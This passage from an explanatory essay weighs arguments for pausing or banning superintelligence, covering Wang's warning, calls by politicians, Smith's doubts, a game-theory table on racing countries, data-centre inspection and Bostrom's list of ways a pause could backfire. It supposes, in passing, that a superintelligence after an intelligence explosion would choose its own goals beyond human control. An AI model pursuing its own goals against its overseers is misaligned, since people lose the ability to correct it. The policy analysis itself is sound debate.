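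In TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang said he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement, or of a system a thousand times smarter than they are. He also called it "lazy" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is making it safe. In a follow-up post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and that Meta wanted AI companies to use most of their computing power for customers rather than for self-improvement.

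Such a limit would slow the feedback loop but not necessarily stop it, and outsiders would have trouble checking how a company used its chips. The Free Press Journal also notes that Wang did not say whether Meta was on the "default path" he wanted the industry to leave.

Some politicians wanted to go further. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. If that estimate is right, the benefit of a year's delay equals its harm when the delay cuts the risk by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. So two people could agree with Hinton about the danger, count only people alive today, and still disagree about a pause because they expect researchers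 to achieve different amounts in a year.

### Would slowing down buy only a few years?

Noah Smith doubts that slowing AI progress would do much about an intelligence explosion. If an explosion starts once AI reaches a certain level, halving the rate of progress might only move the date from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. He thinks alignment research could benefit from the extra time if AI kept improving steadily, but would fall behind at once in an explosion. After that, the superintelligence would choose its own goals. Only a complete halt could prevent this, and Smith doesn't believe anyone could arrange one.

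A delay of a few years may still be worthwhile. If 0.75% of people died each year, about 3.7% would die during a five-year delay. With a starting risk of 20%, the delay would break even if it lowered the risk by about three points, to 17%. Someone who also counted future generations would accept a much smaller improvement. Smith would need to show that five more years of safety research would achieve almost nothing, not just that an explosion would eventually outpace the researchers. If a superintelligence's goals depend on those of the systems that built it, work done before the explosion could affect what happens after it.

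Smith also treats the slowdown as ending when the explosion begins. In the growth equation, though, halving the constant k doubles the length of every stage, including the explosion. In the earlier example with r at 1.5, capability would take about six and a half months to go from 100 to 1,000, instead of about three. The extra time would come when people had the most dangerous systems to study, which is when Bostrom expects research to be most productive. But a company or country would also have the most to gain then by breaking its promise to go slowly.

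### Would competition defeat a ban?

Vinge claimed that banning superintelligence would only let someone else build it first, even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. This claim is a challenge to any agreement to slow down or stop development.

Whether he is right depends partly on how dangerous governments think superintelligence is. Suppose that two countries could each build one. To each country, getting a controllable superintelligence first is worth +100, a rival getting it first is worth −50, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. If one country builds alone, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If both race, they take less care, so it is 25%, and each is equally likely to win if there is no catastrophe. The average results for one country are:

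| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Country stops** | 0 | −240 |
| **Country builds** | −120 | −231 |

If the rival is going to build superintelligence, the country does slightly better by racing, as Vinge would expect. But if it is confident that the rival has stopped, it does better by stopping too. Both would prefer an agreement to stop, and neither would gain by cheating, so the main difficulty is proving to each other that they have stopped.

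If building alone had only a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, it would be worth +45 on average, and a country would gain by cheating even if its rival kept the agreement. With these invented values, that gain disappears once the risk reaches about 9%. Vinge's argument is therefore strongest when governments think the danger is small. His assumption that they could be in deadly fear and still race holds only if they cannot trust or check one another.

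Inspectors can check compliance with a pause while advanced AI requires enormous data centres. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced and about to build dangerous systems, both countries might suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors verify that their biggest AI centres were idle. Verification would become harder as AI got cheaper. OpenAI said in November 2025 that the cost of a given level of intelligence had fallen about 40-fold a year. At that rate, a system that cost $1 million to run would cost $25,000 after one year and $625 after two. A ban might slow this fall, but only if it covered research on algorithms and chips as well as the training of large models.

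Bostrom also lists many ways in which even a well-meant pause could backfire. For example:

- A pause that comes too early might seem pointless, so people would refuse a later one that could have helped.
- Development might move to companies or countries that take less care.
- An exemption for national security might put most of the work in military hands.
- Chips and algorithms might continue to improve, so that AI would advance explosively once the pause ended.
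- The organisation that enforced the pause might become a tool of political repression.

Bostrom finds fewer of these problems when a leading company voluntarily uses part of its lead to take precautions. Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months shows that a company can hold back despite competition. But such a pause ends when rivals catch up, and he thinks the leading projects are only a few months apart. A longer pause would need governments, which brings back the problems of enforcement and military exemptions.

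An international ban could also last too long. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait a little longer. If the decision always fell to people who were neither very old nor very ill, each generation might find it sensible to wait a few more decades, and superintelligence would never arrive. He considers this a serious loss, because he expects superintelligence to save many lives. Few of those who want a halt openly seek a permanent one. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty without an end date, but they seem to want superintelligence eventually, and the October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition only until researchers reach a consensus and the public agrees. Someone would have to judge when that had happened, and competing governments might not accept the same judge.
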